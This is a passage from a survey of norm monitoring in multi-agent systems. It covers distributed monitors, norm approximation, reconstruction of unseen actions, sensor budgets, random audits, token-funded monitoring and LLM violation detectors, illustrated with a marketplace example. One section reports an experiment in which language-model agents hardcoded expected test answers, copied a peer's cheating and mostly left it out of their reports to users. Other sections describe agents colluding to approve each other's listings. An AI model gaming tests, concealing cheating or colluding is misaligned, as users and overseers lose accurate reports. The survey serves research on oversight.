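The violation occurs at step 1, but no monitor has all three facts then. The density monitor can detect it at step 2 and the others only at step 3, so the operator should assign this norm to the density monitor. A direct link between the lane and permit monitors would let them detect the violation at step 2 as well, but would require more messages. Monitors also have to match each report with the time it refers to. The car has a permit at step 2, so a monitor that compared only the latest facts would miss the violation.

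Testerink and colleagues call a monitor perfect if it detects every violation as soon as it occurs, delayed if it detects every violation eventually, and flawed if it may never detect some. A network that detects a violation does so within as many steps as it has monitors, which limits how much history each monitor has to store. A network of flawed monitors can still detect every violation. Suppose a norm applies to orders paid for by card or online wallet. A monitor that sees only card payments and another that sees only wallet payments each miss violations, but together they cover every order.

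Network delays can make the shipping monitor wrongly count a parcel as late. Suppose the carrier sends its scans to the payment service every hour, and the payment service forwards them to the monitor an hour later. If the monitor gave its verdict at midnight on Friday, it would count a parcel scanned at 23:30 as late because the scan would not have arrived yet. It has to wait until two o'clock on Saturday morning, when every scan from before midnight has arrived.

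The method assumes that all monitors work in step and that no report gets lost. The second assumption is riskier, because once the delay for a fact has passed without a report of it, the algorithm of Testerink and colleagues treats the fact as false. If the scan of a shipped parcel were lost, the algorithm would treat the parcel as never shipped, and a monitor designed to report only real violations would wrongly report a seller who had shipped on time. Each monitor also stores every state the system might have been in, and the number of possible states can grow exponentially with the number of facts. Testerink and colleagues expect progression, which rewrites a formula after each event, to reduce the memory this takes.

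*Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) later examined how such networks can cope with failures and attacks. Testerink gives privacy as one reason to decentralise, since rules may forbid anyone to collect all the data in one place, as when government departments may not see one another's files. Forwarding every observation to every neighbour does not solve that problem, because the data still gets to every monitor that a path of links can reach. To protect buyers' messages, the marketplace's monitors would have to send one another verdicts or summaries instead.

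### Changing the norm to fit the monitor

If better observation would take too many resources, the designer can replace the norm with one that the monitor can check. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, describe a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about the current state. They look for a new norm that uses only these questions and that an agent can break only by also breaking the original. Of the norms that meet both conditions, they choose the one that misses the fewest violations of the original.

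Their example is a road with a 60 mph speed limit, on which cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph. The camera can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. The table compares their approximation, which forbids speeds above 70, with the opposite choice of flagging every car that might be speeding.

| Actual speed | Original norm | Camera's answer to "above 70?" | Forbid speeds above 70 | Flag every possible violation |
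|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Kept | No | Not flagged | Wrongly flagged |
| 70 | Broken | No | Missed | Flagged |
| 80 | Broken | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |

The stricter policy catches all speeding but flags every car on the road. Alechina and colleagues would rather miss violations than punish agents unfairly. The stricter policy might be reasonable if a flag led only to a closer inspection and the camera were more precise.

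To construct the new norm, they approximate each of its parts from one of two sides. The inner approximation φ⁻ of a condition φ is the broadest condition the monitor can check that guarantees φ. The outer approximation φ⁺ is the narrowest condition the monitor can check that φ guarantees. With c for the activating condition and d for the deadline, the norms change as follows:

```
prohibition  (c, P(φ), d)  becomes  (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺)
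obligation   (c, O(φ), d)  becomes  (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)
```

Each change favours the agent. Both norms now apply in fewer situations. The prohibition forbids less and may end sooner, while the obligation can be fulfilled in more ways and may have a later deadline. For the 60 mph limit, "drive at 60" becomes "drive at 70 or less".

The marketplace can apply the same rules. If its monitor sees only gateway messages, the best approximation of the payment norm forbids asking for outside payment in those messages. If the carrier uploads its scans once a day at noon, without the times, the monitor can only check whether the carrier scanned a parcel by noon on Saturday. The approximate shipping norm would therefore use that deadline, and a parcel scanned at nine on Saturday morning would pass. In Alechina and colleagues' own example of an obligation, a university requires lecturers to return feedback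 on time. A program cannot easily judge the quality of feedback, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, so a long but useless comment would count.

Agents can exploit such gaps. Alechina and colleagues argue that norm-aware agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But a seller that learns that only gateway requests are penalized has a good reason to use email. Criado and Such object that an online market cannot rewrite trading law to match what it can observe. The marketplace could address both problems by keeping the original norm and using the approximation only to decide when to apply automatic penalties. A buyer who produced an email from seller 12 could still prove a violation.

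Finding the best approximation takes time exponential in the size of the norms, and Alechina and colleagues show that no method can avoid this in general, under an assumption standard in cryptography. This hardly matters for the marketplace's two short norms. The guarantee that nobody will be punished unfairly also depends on correct background facts. If the camera sometimes returns "yes" for a car at 60, the approximate norm will still lead to false accusations.

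### Reconstructing actions that nobody observed

Criado and Such's monitor deduces the actions it missed from what it observed before and after them. Their approach changes neither the norm nor the observers.

In their example, three robots, r1, r2 and r3, move among six offices, a to f, and every robot has to move at every step. To prevent collisions, no robot may enter an office that another robot occupies when the move starts. Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. The monitor also has a map of the building and the robots' starting positions.

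| | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting office | a | d | e |
| First move | a to b, on camera | d to a, unseen | e to a, unseen |
| Second move | b to c, on camera | a to e, unseen | a to b, on camera |

In the first step, r2 and r3 both enter office a, which r1 occupies when they set off. Both break the norm, but an ordinary monitor detects neither violation because no camera covers their corridors. The reconstruction proceeds as follows:

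1. The monitor lists the moves open to the unseen robots. From d, r2 can go to a or e. From e, r3 can go to a, d or f.
2. In the second step, a camera films r3 going from a to b, so r3 was in a after the first step. This rules out d and f and leaves only the move from e to a.
3. Office a was occupied, so r3 broke the norm. Criado and Such call this an identified violation, because the monitor has established the exact action.
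4. The monitor cannot tell whether r2 went to a or e. Robot r1 occupied a and r3 occupied e, so either move was forbidden. This is a discovered violation: r2 certainly broke the norm, but the monitor cannot establish how.

In the second step, r3 breaks the norm again by entering b while r1 is there. An ordinary monitor detects this violation, because cameras filmed both r1's arrival in b and r3's move.

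The discovered violation by r2 depends on the rule that robots have to move. If r2 could have waited in d, it would have had a permitted option, and the monitor could not conclude anything about r2. The violation by r3 would still be certain, since the camera showed it leaving a. Because r2 could not wait, it had no permitted move, and Criado and Such note that such cases can reveal a badly designed norm.

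The method has two versions. Full reconstruction finds every combination of moves by the unseen robots that fits the observations, and keeps the moves that occur in all of them. In the example there are two combinations, and r3's move from e to a is in both. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, so full reconstruction is practical only for small systems. Approximate reconstruction lists the possible moves of each robot separately. If only one move is possible, the robot must have made it. If several are possible and all are forbidden, the monitor has discovered a violation. The running time of approximate reconstruction grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

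Criado and Such tested the approximate version in simulated buildings with 3 to 500 offices, randomly placed corridors and cameras, and 2 to 250 robots that chose their moves at random. The table shows the percentage of violations detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Ordinary monitor | Identified by reconstruction | Also discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
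| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

With cameras on 40 percent of the corridors, reconstruction raised the share of violations detected from 31 to 52 percent, although for 12 of those percentage points the monitor could not identify the forbidden move. Without any cameras, it detected nothing. Criado and Such could also run full reconstruction in buildings with at most ten offices and five robots. There, at 40 percent coverage, full reconstruction identified 68 percent of violations, while the approximate version identified 67 percent and discovered another 5 percent.

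The gain from reconstruction depends on how many options the agents have. Another test varied camera coverage at random. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, an ordinary monitor found 51 percent of violations, while reconstruction identified 98 percent, because a robot's position often left it only one way to go. When corridors connected every pair of offices, the ordinary monitor found 42 percent, while reconstruction identified 49 percent and discovered 7 percent.

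A seller agent has far more options than a robot in a corridor, so its unseen actions are harder to reconstruct. If several buyers cancel after contacting seller 12, the seller may have asked them for bank transfers, or they may have found a better price. Parcel movements are easier to reconstruct. Suppose the carrier's scanner fails on Friday, the parcel arrives on Saturday morning, and delivery takes at least twelve hours. Then seller 12 must have shipped the parcel before midnight, and the monitor can confirm compliance without a scan.

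### Why some verdicts remain out of reach

A monitor with gaps can confirm that an action took place but usually not that it didn't. Criado and Such therefore assign these verdicts, where "found" means that the monitor observed or reconstructed the action:

| | Action found | Action not found, some agents' actions unknown | Action not found, all agents' actions known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation to perform it | Kept | Unknown | Broken |
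| Prohibition of it | Broken | Unknown | Kept |

A monitor needs only one observation to confirm that an agent fulfilled an obligation, but if it missed an action, it cannot conclude that the obligation was violated, because the missed action may have fulfilled it. One observation is also enough to prove that an agent broke a prohibition, but if the monitor missed any action, it cannot rule out a violation. Reconstruction helps by filling in missing actions and, in the robots' case, by showing that every action open to r2 was forbidden.

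This is inconvenient for the marketplace, which needs to detect violations of the shipping norm to issue penalties and compliance with the payment norm to reward sellers. A scan on Thursday proves that seller 12 shipped on time, but a missing scan proves that it shipped late only if the carrier reliably reports every scan. Any automatic penalty for late shipping depends on that assumption. For the payment norm, one request in the gateway's log proves a violation, but a clean log does not prove compliance as long as sellers can use email.

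To escape this limit, the monitor only has to observe every occurrence of the action that the norm regulates and establish when the norm applied. If the marketplace receives all scans of order 7's parcel, for example, it can reach either verdict on the shipping norm without reading any messages.

### Choosing where to look under a budget

Monitoring every action is usually too expensive, so an operator has to choose which ones to cover. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, gives each sensor a price and a list of the actions and facts it observes, then looks for the set of sensors that best covers the norms within a budget.

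In Criado's example, a smart home has three norms: nobody may raise the thermostat, nobody may lower it, and nobody may open the window while the air conditioner is on. One sensor unit observes the air conditioner and thermostat and costs 5. Another observes the window and costs 1. The budget is 5. For each norm, the coverage score counts the share of its elements that the sensors can observe. Each thermostat norm has one element, the forbidden action. The window norm has three: opening the window, the air conditioner being on (when the norm starts to apply), and the air conditioner being off (when it stops applying).

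| Sensors | Cost | Coverage score | Violations detected in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1/3 = 1/3 | 0 of 2 |
| Air conditioner and thermostat | 5 | 1 + 1 + 2/3 = 8/3 | 1 of 2 |
| Both | 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 of 2 |

In this example, someone turns on the air conditioner, raises the thermostat and then opens the window. The cheap window sensor detects neither violation, because it registers the open window but not whether the air conditioner is on. The expensive unit detects the temperature change. The budget doesn't cover both devices, so the expensive unit is the best choice.

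Finding the best set of sensors is NP-hard, so Criado uses a greedy algorithm. It builds two sets by repeatedly adding sensors that fit the remaining budget, choosing the largest increase in score for one set and the largest increase per unit of cost for the other, and keeps the better set. The score has diminishing returns because a sensor adds less when others already cover some of the same elements. For such scores, the algorithm always reaches at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32 percent, of the best possible score.

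This guarantee is weak, and it applies to the coverage score, not the number of violations detected. The score also counts a third of a rule for the window sensor, even though that sensor cannot check the rule alone. In practice, the algorithm performed much better than the guarantee suggests. In random simulations small enough to test every set of sensors, it detected 83 to 89 percent of the violations and fulfilments that the best set detected. Across all of Criado's experiments, it detected 7 to 29 percent more than a method that bought the cheapest sensors.

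Criado also tested a dynamic monitor that predicted the agents' next actions and chose new sensors at every step. In most of the random simulations, it detected slightly more than the fixed set. But in four standard planning problems, such as delivering goods and moving through a grid, the fixed set detected more, ranging from 17 percent more to over twice as much. In three of the four, almost any action was possible at each step, so the predictions were often wrong.

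The dynamic monitor's coverage moved around, so it also couldn't rule out that an unobserved action had occurred while the sensor was off. If a sensor covers an action for the whole time a norm applies, the absence of an observation shows that the action didn't occur, and the monitor can confirm broken obligations and kept prohibitions. A marketplace that can read only a tenth of all messages would therefore do better to read every message for a tenth of its orders than a tenth of the messages for every order, because only the first method can show that a seller made no request through the gateway during a particular order.

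In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi weight each norm by the harm that violating it causes, then look for the set of monitors within budget that covers the norms with the greatest total harm. Their better heuristic repeatedly picks the norm with the most harm per unit of additional cost, counting monitors already selected as free. For example, if the marketplace has paid for a text classifier to detect requests for outside payment, checking messages for threats costs little more. The heuristic handled almost 300 norms in under a second, whereas trying every combination became impractical with far fewer. The researchers assume that penalties deter every violation the monitors can detect, so their results show how well a placement covers norms but not how agents respond to it.

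Sellers may learn which places a fixed set of sensors covers. In the simulations by Criado and by Criado and Such, the agents did not try to avoid observation. A robot that knew the camera positions and wanted to enter occupied offices would use corridors without cameras, and the detection rate could fall far below the 31 or 52 percent in the tests.

### What random checks can guarantee

Random checks leave no place where an agent can be sure that nobody is looking. Suppose the marketplace checks each order independently with probability p, and a check always detects a violation if there is one. If a seller breaks the norm on k orders, the probability that the marketplace detects at least one violation is

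1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The expression (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k violations escape.

| Orders with a violation | Checking 5% of orders | Checking 20% of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 59 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

Checking one order in twenty will almost certainly catch a seller that asks every buyer for a bank transfer, but will probably miss one that asks only once. If a monitor checks a fraction p of orders and detects a fraction q of the violations it examines, its chance of detecting any given violation is pq. At one order in twenty, a monitor that detects every violation it examines has a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one of 59 violations. If it detects only 80 percent of those it examines, the chance falls to 91 percent.

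A low detection rate can still deter violations if the penalty is high enough. A seller that cares only about money loses on average from a violation if the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the profit. If an outside payment saves seller 12 a commission of €4 and the marketplace checks 5 percent of orders, the penalty has to exceed €80. This assumes that the marketplace can collect the penalty. Alechina, Halpern and Kash point out that fines may be impossible where agents can leave and return under a new identity. They also show that, in some settings, a designer can make the probability of a violation as small as desired but not zero.

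Random checks also provide evidence that an agent is complying with a prohibition, which is otherwise hard to establish with a partial monitor. Suppose the marketplace checks 299 randomly chosen orders from seller 12 and finds no requests. If at least 1 percent of the seller's orders contained one, the chance of finding none would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 percent. The marketplace can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent. That may be enough for a reward or a good rating, but it doesn't prove that any particular unchecked order was free of requests.

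The calculation works only if sellers cannot tell which orders the marketplace will check and a check can detect every kind of violation. If a check covers only gateway messages, q is zero for emailed requests, so the marketplace will not detect them however many orders it checks. To include email in the sample, the marketplace has to place its own test orders or rely on reports from buyers' agents.

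## Why would agents watch one another, and can their reports be trusted?

Buyers' agents could report the emails that the marketplace never sees, but reporting takes effort and most of the benefit goes to others. If seller 12 loses its account because of one buyer's complaint, every later buyer is safer, including those that never checked anything. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which tests language models in games about contributing to a common pool, calls this a second-order dilemma, in which each agent would rather leave enforcement to others.

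Suppose n buyers see the same suspicious listing. Checking it costs a buyer €1. If at least one buyer checks, the marketplace removes the listing and every buyer avoids a loss of €10. A buyer that knew what the others would do would check only if none of them did. If the buyers cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, then in equilibrium each skips the check with a probability q that satisfies 1 = 10·qⁿ⁻¹. At this probability, the cost of checking equals the expected loss from leaving it to the others.

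| Buyers | Chance that a given buyer checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

Adding watchers therefore makes detection slightly less likely. If each buyer stood to lose less than €1, nobody would check at all.

*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) reviews a related game by Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom, in which one farmer may steal irrigation water and the farmer waiting for the next turn may take the trouble to monitor. In equilibrium, both usually act at random, the first stealing some of the time and the second monitoring some of the time. A heavier penalty leads the second farmer to monitor less, because less monitoring is enough to make stealing unprofitable. With two farmers, the one who monitors protects their own water. In a large group, this benefit is shared among many farmers, so each has little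 incentive to monitor.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed metanorms, under which agents also punish those that fail to punish violators. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) discusses them as a remedy for free-riding. But enforcing metanorms requires detecting which agents kept quiet about a violation, and the marketplace cannot distinguish a buyer that ignored seller 12's email from one that never received it.

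Agents that do watch may also have reasons to stay silent or to accuse a competitor falsely.

### What people do without payment

People sometimes enforce norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Berger and Hevenstone (2016), in *Norm enforcement in the city revisited*, tested this in Bern, Zurich and New York. At crowded tram and subway stops, one researcher threw an empty bottle near a bin in front of commuters while the other recorded their reactions. Fradera (2016), in *Researchers chucked litter on the streets of New York and Bern*, gives the main figures. In Bern, commuters reacted to nearly half of the bottles. They showed subtle disapproval, such as shaking their heads, in a quarter of cases, picked up the bottle in 13 percent and confronted the litterer in 10 percent. In New York, they reacted in a third of cases and confronted the litterer in 4 percent.

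These percentages count a reaction from anyone in the crowd, so a particular commuter was much less likely to step in. People also reacted less often when the researchers had placed rubbish bags around the bin. Somebody then confronted the litterer in under 3 percent of cases and picked up the bottle in about 1 percent, compared with nearly 8 percent and 16 percent when the area was clean. If buyers behave similarly, they will report least in the parts of the marketplace where violations are most common.

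*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) describes another field experiment, in which people did not punish worse violations more, and concern about retaliation grew with severity. The marketplace could protect reporters by keeping their names secret, but this would also make it safer to accuse someone falsely.

### What language-model agents do without payment

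Language models differ widely in whether they report a peer. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, formed 420 teams of three agents, using seven models. Each agent had a coding task in which one test contradicted the instructions, so honest code could not pass every test. In 140 teams, a scripted fourth member announced in the team chat that it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code. The researchers then checked whether the agents' final reports to the user mentioned this cheating.

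Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported the cheating in 87 to 97 percent of cases, while those running on the other five models did so in 0 to 20 percent. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat raised the overall rate only from 29 to 31 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the fourth member had confessed, the experiment tested willingness to report, not the ability to detect cheating. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had nothing to report, because they submitted their work without opening the message. The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated themselves. For the other models, reporting a peer might have drawn attention to their own code.

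The agents almost never confronted the cheat. Of 420 agents, 332 read the confession, but they posted only 11 messages responding to it or discussing their own tasks. Two Claude Opus agents urged the cheat to tell its user. Some agents may have stayed silent because their instructions told them not to discuss their tasks with one another.

An agent that learns of a violation may also copy it. Agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78 percent of cases when the fourth member said nothing and in 98 percent after it confessed to cheating. When the fourth member instead said it had left the test failing and explained why, the rate was 45 percent.

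Experiments are less encouraging about enforcement that agents must pay for. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish one another after each round of a game about contributing to a common pool. This option sustains cooperation among people, but it produced no gain among the agents at any model size tested. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their own games. In 30 runs, they proposed that an administrator impose penalties, but never that agents pay to punish one another.

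Agents enforce norms in conversation, which takes very little effort. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network used only by AI agents, and found that risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that enforced norms. The study did not measure whether these replies changed anyone's behaviour. A marketplace that admits agents from many makers could expect some reports without paying for them, but it could not predict how many or from whom.

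### Paying monitors in tokens

Fines cannot reliably pay for monitoring in an open system, because a violator can abandon its account and return under a new name. Alechina and colleagues (2016) therefore propose funding monitoring through a fee for using the system. Agents pay the fee in scrip, an internal currency of tokens, and earn tokens by detecting violations.

Their example is a website on which agents post content. In the marketplace, the posts could be public listings, which must not ask for bank transfers. Another agent checks each listing before it appears. The model makes these assumptions:

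- There are n agents. In each round, one agent chosen at random has something to list, and publishing it is worth 1 to that agent.
- Checking a listing costs the monitor α, which is between 0 and 1.
- A fraction b of listings break the norm by mistake. A check always detects the violation, and the monitor can prove it by pointing to the text.
- Agents value a payoff less the later it comes. A payoff one time unit away, or n rounds, counts only δ times as much as one now, where δ is below 1.

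A round then proceeds as follows:

1. The seller pays one token to a randomly chosen agent.
2. Every other agent with fewer than k tokens volunteers to check the listing, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the monitor finds nothing wrong, the listing appears and the monitor earns nothing.
4. If the monitor finds a violation, the system discards the listing. A randomly chosen agent with at least 1/b tokens pays the monitor 1/b tokens.

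A check uncovers a violation with probability b and then earns 1/b tokens, so it earns b × 1/b = 1 token on average, which is the price of a listing. Randomly chosen agents collect the fees and pay the rewards so that the total number of tokens stays the same. If the operator did this instead, a run of lucky monitors would add so many tokens that nobody would need to volunteer, and a run of unlucky ones would leave too few for sellers to pay for their listings.

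Tokens are useful only for publishing listings. An agent with none may miss a chance to publish worth 1, so it has a good reason to monitor. An agent with many would not use an extra token for a long time, so the token's discounted value may be less than α. Alechina and colleagues prove that if agents are numerous and patient enough, there is a threshold k at which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Monitors then check every listing, and no violation gets through.

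Another equilibrium has k = 0, where nobody monitors and every listing appears unchecked. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the operator announce the equilibrium it wants and ask agents to follow it.

### A marketplace with 1,000 agents

Alechina and colleagues simulated the system with two tokens per agent, a threshold of k = 5 and violations in b = 20 percent of posts. The reward for finding a violation is therefore five tokens. Suppose seller 12 has two tokens. It volunteers, and in four checks out of five it finds nothing and still has two. If it finds a violation, it has seven tokens and stops volunteering until it has fewer than five. Over 1,000 listings, sellers pay 1,000 tokens in fees, and monitors earn about the same amount by finding about 200 violations.

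In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the theoretical prediction for a million rounds. Even when every agent started with either no tokens or nine, the distribution approached the prediction after only about five rounds per agent. With 100 agents, the deviations were about ten times larger, which Alechina and colleagues thought might still be tolerable. The researchers programmed the agents to follow the threshold strategy, so the results show that the token supply is stable but not that real agents would choose this strategy.

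According to the theory, every possible division of the tokens is equally likely in the long run. With an average of two tokens per agent, about three in ten agents have none at any given time and so cannot publish anything. Issuing more tokens would help, but agents stop volunteering once the average reaches the threshold. The random payments also allow some free-riding, because an agent that never monitors still occasionally receives a fee, which it can spend on a listing.

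New agents start with no tokens. If they started with two, seller 12 could publish two listings without monitoring anything, leave, and return as seller 340 with two more. The drawback is that an honest newcomer must check other sellers' listings, or wait for a random fee, before it can publish its first one.

### When violations are deliberate

A seller may deliberately break the rules by asking for bank transfers, because such a listing is worth more to it. Alechina and colleagues prove that perfect detection is then impossible in equilibrium. If monitors caught every violation, sellers would stop committing them. Monitors would then stop checking, because they earn tokens only for finding violations, and violations would become profitable again.

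The operator can instead leave some listings unchecked and choose them after the seller has submitted its text. If it has listings checked with probability 1 − 1/κ, a forbidden listing gets through with probability 1/κ. Its average value is κ × 1/κ = 1, the same as that of an honest listing, so the seller gains nothing by breaking the norm. The operator also chooses a tolerable violation rate β\* and pays 1/β\* tokens for each violation found. To keep the actual rate β near this target, it checks listings with probability

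1 − β\*/(βκ)

which rises when violations become more common and falls when they become rarer.

Suppose a forbidden listing is worth κ = 1.25 and the marketplace tolerates violations in 1 percent of listings. It has monitors check a fifth of all listings and pays them 100 tokens for each violation they find. Out of 10,000 listings, about 100 break the rule by asking for bank transfers. Monitors catch about 20 of these, and the other 80 appear on the marketplace. The operator can make violations as rare as it likes by tolerating a lower rate, but it cannot eliminate them.

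The rewards grow as violations become rarer, which makes them harder to fund. If agents have two tokens on average, hardly any will ever have 100, so for a reward of that size the marketplace would need to collect one token from each of 100 agents. When Alechina and colleagues simulated this for rewards of five tokens, the distribution of tokens remained stable, although more agents had none.

### Norms that depend on judgement

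A false accusation earns nothing in the 2016 design, because the monitor has to point to the forbidden text. That check does not work for a rule against misleading product descriptions, because honest monitors may disagree about what is misleading. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) addresses such norms, using Wikipedia's editorial standards as an example. It replaces the single monitor with a randomly chosen committee that votes on each submission. Nobody can check whether a vote is correct, so payments depend on whether it agrees with the majority. This technique, called peer prediction, relies on honest voters usually agreeing.

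A monitor that votes "acceptable" with the majority receives nothing. One that disagrees with the majority pays the seller a token. One that votes "unacceptable" with the majority receives a reward from the seller, which is close to (1 − b)/b tokens if monitors rarely make mistakes. With b = 20 percent, the reward is about four tokens, and the strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy when the others vote honestly | Average tokens per vote |
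|---|---|
| Vote "acceptable" without looking | 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2 |
| Vote "unacceptable" without looking | 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 |
| Check and vote honestly | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |

The exact formula sets the reward slightly lower, so that always voting "unacceptable" loses tokens too.

If each monitor errs in 10 percent of cases, independently of the others, a committee of ten wrongly accepts only about 0.015 percent of bad listings. Ten checks per listing are expensive, and the scheme makes no sense for the agents if the checks together cost more than the listing is worth. Alechina and colleagues therefore suggest starting with five monitors and adding five more only if fewer than four agree. This needs about 5.4 monitors on average and lets through about 0.06 percent of bad listings, just above their target of 0.05 percent.

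The committee also deters deliberate violations. Suppose sellers judge their own listings correctly 95 percent of the time and the committee makes almost no mistakes. A listing the seller believes is forbidden then has a 5 percent chance of appearing, compared with 95 percent for one the seller believes is acceptable. The forbidden listing would have to be worth about 19 times as much as the acceptable one for the seller to gain by submitting it instead.

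Honest voting is only one equilibrium. Another is for every monitor to always vote "acceptable", since none can then gain by voting differently. Alechina and colleagues expect honest voting to prevail because most members want the community's standards upheld, which is plausible for Wikipedia but less so for sellers judging their rivals. If all ten monitors are language-model agents running on the same model, they may make the same mistake, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

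### Collusion and changing demand

Sellers may also cooperate to evade checks. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues consider this problem in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), a fuller version of the 2016 work. Members of a coalition volunteer as monitors and then approve one another's listings without checking them. If the coalition has m of the n agents, a member's listing goes to another member with probability (m − 1)/n. Requiring several monitors to approve each listing lowers the probability that all of them belong to the coalition, which the table shows for a marketplace of 1,000 agents.

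| Monitors per listing | Coalition of 51 | Coalition of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Alechina and colleagues expect that three monitors will be enough in practice. Whether they are depends on how easily one company can open accounts. Starting new accounts without tokens does not prevent a company from registering 200 of them, because those accounts can earn tokens by monitoring. The model also leaves out bribes. A seller willing to arrange payments outside the marketplace could also pay its monitor there, offering more than the reward is worth.

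Tokens motivate only agents that want to use the service, and the model assumes that every agent always has something to post. Buyers don't post listings, so sellers would do most of the checking. A seller about to close its account would have no reason to help. Changes in membership also affect the token supply. If 500 newcomers without tokens joined 1,000 agents holding 2,000 tokens in total, the average would fall from 2 tokens per agent to 1.33. Alechina and colleagues would correct this by multiplying every balance by the same factor, here 1.5.

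The mechanism covers only norms that forbid single actions, and it assumes that any agent can check any other. It could screen public listings, but it could not show whether seller 12 shipped on time or what that seller wrote in a private email.

### Discouraging false reports

The marketplace still depends on recipients to report private emails. If a buyer reports that seller 12 asked for a bank transfer, the best evidence is a message with seller 12's digital signature, which the buyer cannot forge. But the buyer can leave out other messages, such as its own earlier question about paying directly. Seller 12 could also avoid signing anything by asking over the phone.

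The marketplace can cross-check the report by asking other buyers whether seller 12 made them the same offer. This works if the seller approached every buyer, but if it approached only one, no other buyer can confirm the report. A rival that controls several buyer accounts can also use them to back up its own false reports.

If the penalty for a false report is high enough, random audits of reports can deter lying, just as random checks of orders deter violations. A reporter can escape this penalty if it can disappear and return under a new name. Investigators also need evidence beyond the report itself to judge whether it is true.

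The marketplace could use a reputation score to give more weight to reporters whose earlier reports proved correct. But a dishonest agent can build a good score by accurately reporting minor violations, then rely on that score to make one valuable lie more credible. Newcomers have no record, so the marketplace may ignore a true report from a buyer that was cheated on its first order.

None of these measures gives a silent buyer a reason to report a violation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bounty for agents that do, paid only after an automated or human overseer has verified the report. Verification makes invented accusations unprofitable as long as the overseer can tell them from true ones. It does not stop a buyer's agent from provoking a violation, for example by asking seller after seller for a discount on bank transfers and reporting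 those that agree. A bounty larger than seller 12's discount gives a buyer a reason to report the offer, but the buyer can also take the discount first and claim the bounty afterwards.

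## How well do language models detect norm violations?

A formal monitor can check the payment norm only after something else has identified which messages ask for outside payment. Seller 12 can phrase such a request in many ways. "Let's settle this directly" could be a request for outside payment or an offer to resolve a complaint, and the rest of the conversation usually shows which. A language model can read the norm and the conversation as written, so nobody has to list the forbidden phrases in advance.

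Researchers in normative multi-agent systems had further reasons to try language models. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the field had never settled on one notation for norms, and that researchers mostly tested their monitors in small, unchanging domains and these monitors might fail elsewhere.

### The 2024 pilot study

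He et al. generated 80 stories about a family of four at home. Each story listed 6 to 30 events, such as Emily moving a tomato to a white crate, with different people's actions interleaved. The ten norms included a ban on entering an occupied bathroom and an obligation to keep most fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator. Three language models judged every story against every norm. Three people also judged each story, and their majority answer counted as correct.

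ChatGPT-4 gave the correct answer in 86 percent of cases, Mixtral in 81 percent and Llama 2 in 58 percent. ChatGPT-4 missed 51 percent of the violations that people found and wrongly reported a violation in 4 percent of the other cases. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 80 percent, roughly 6 points below ChatGPT-4. Some of the misses were abstentions, because He and colleagues counted "cannot be determined" as "no violation".

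ChatGPT-4 did better on prohibitions (90 percent) than on obligations (83 percent). The results also depended on the prompt, in which He and colleagues had to tell the models that nobody else was in the house and that any event missing from the story had not happened. A marketplace could not truthfully tell a model that events missing from its log had not happened, because seller 12 may have sent emails that were not logged.

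### Newer models and longer records

Newer models make few errors on questions about norms in short stories. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, by some of the same researchers as the pilot, tested five models on 30 stories of about 100 words and on comic-strip versions of them. GPT-4o answered 98.75 percent of the questions correctly for the text and 92.5 percent for the comics. The models had the most trouble with metanorms. Each story featured only one norm, so the task was easier than the pilot's.

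Violations remain harder to detect in longer records. For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated 318 customer-service conversations averaging 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each. They secretly replaced some of the service agent's guidelines with faulty ones, so they knew which turns broke which guideline. For every turn, the judge had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it. The ranges below cover health care, insurance and airlines.

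| Judge | Violating turns detected | Conversations with every turn judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
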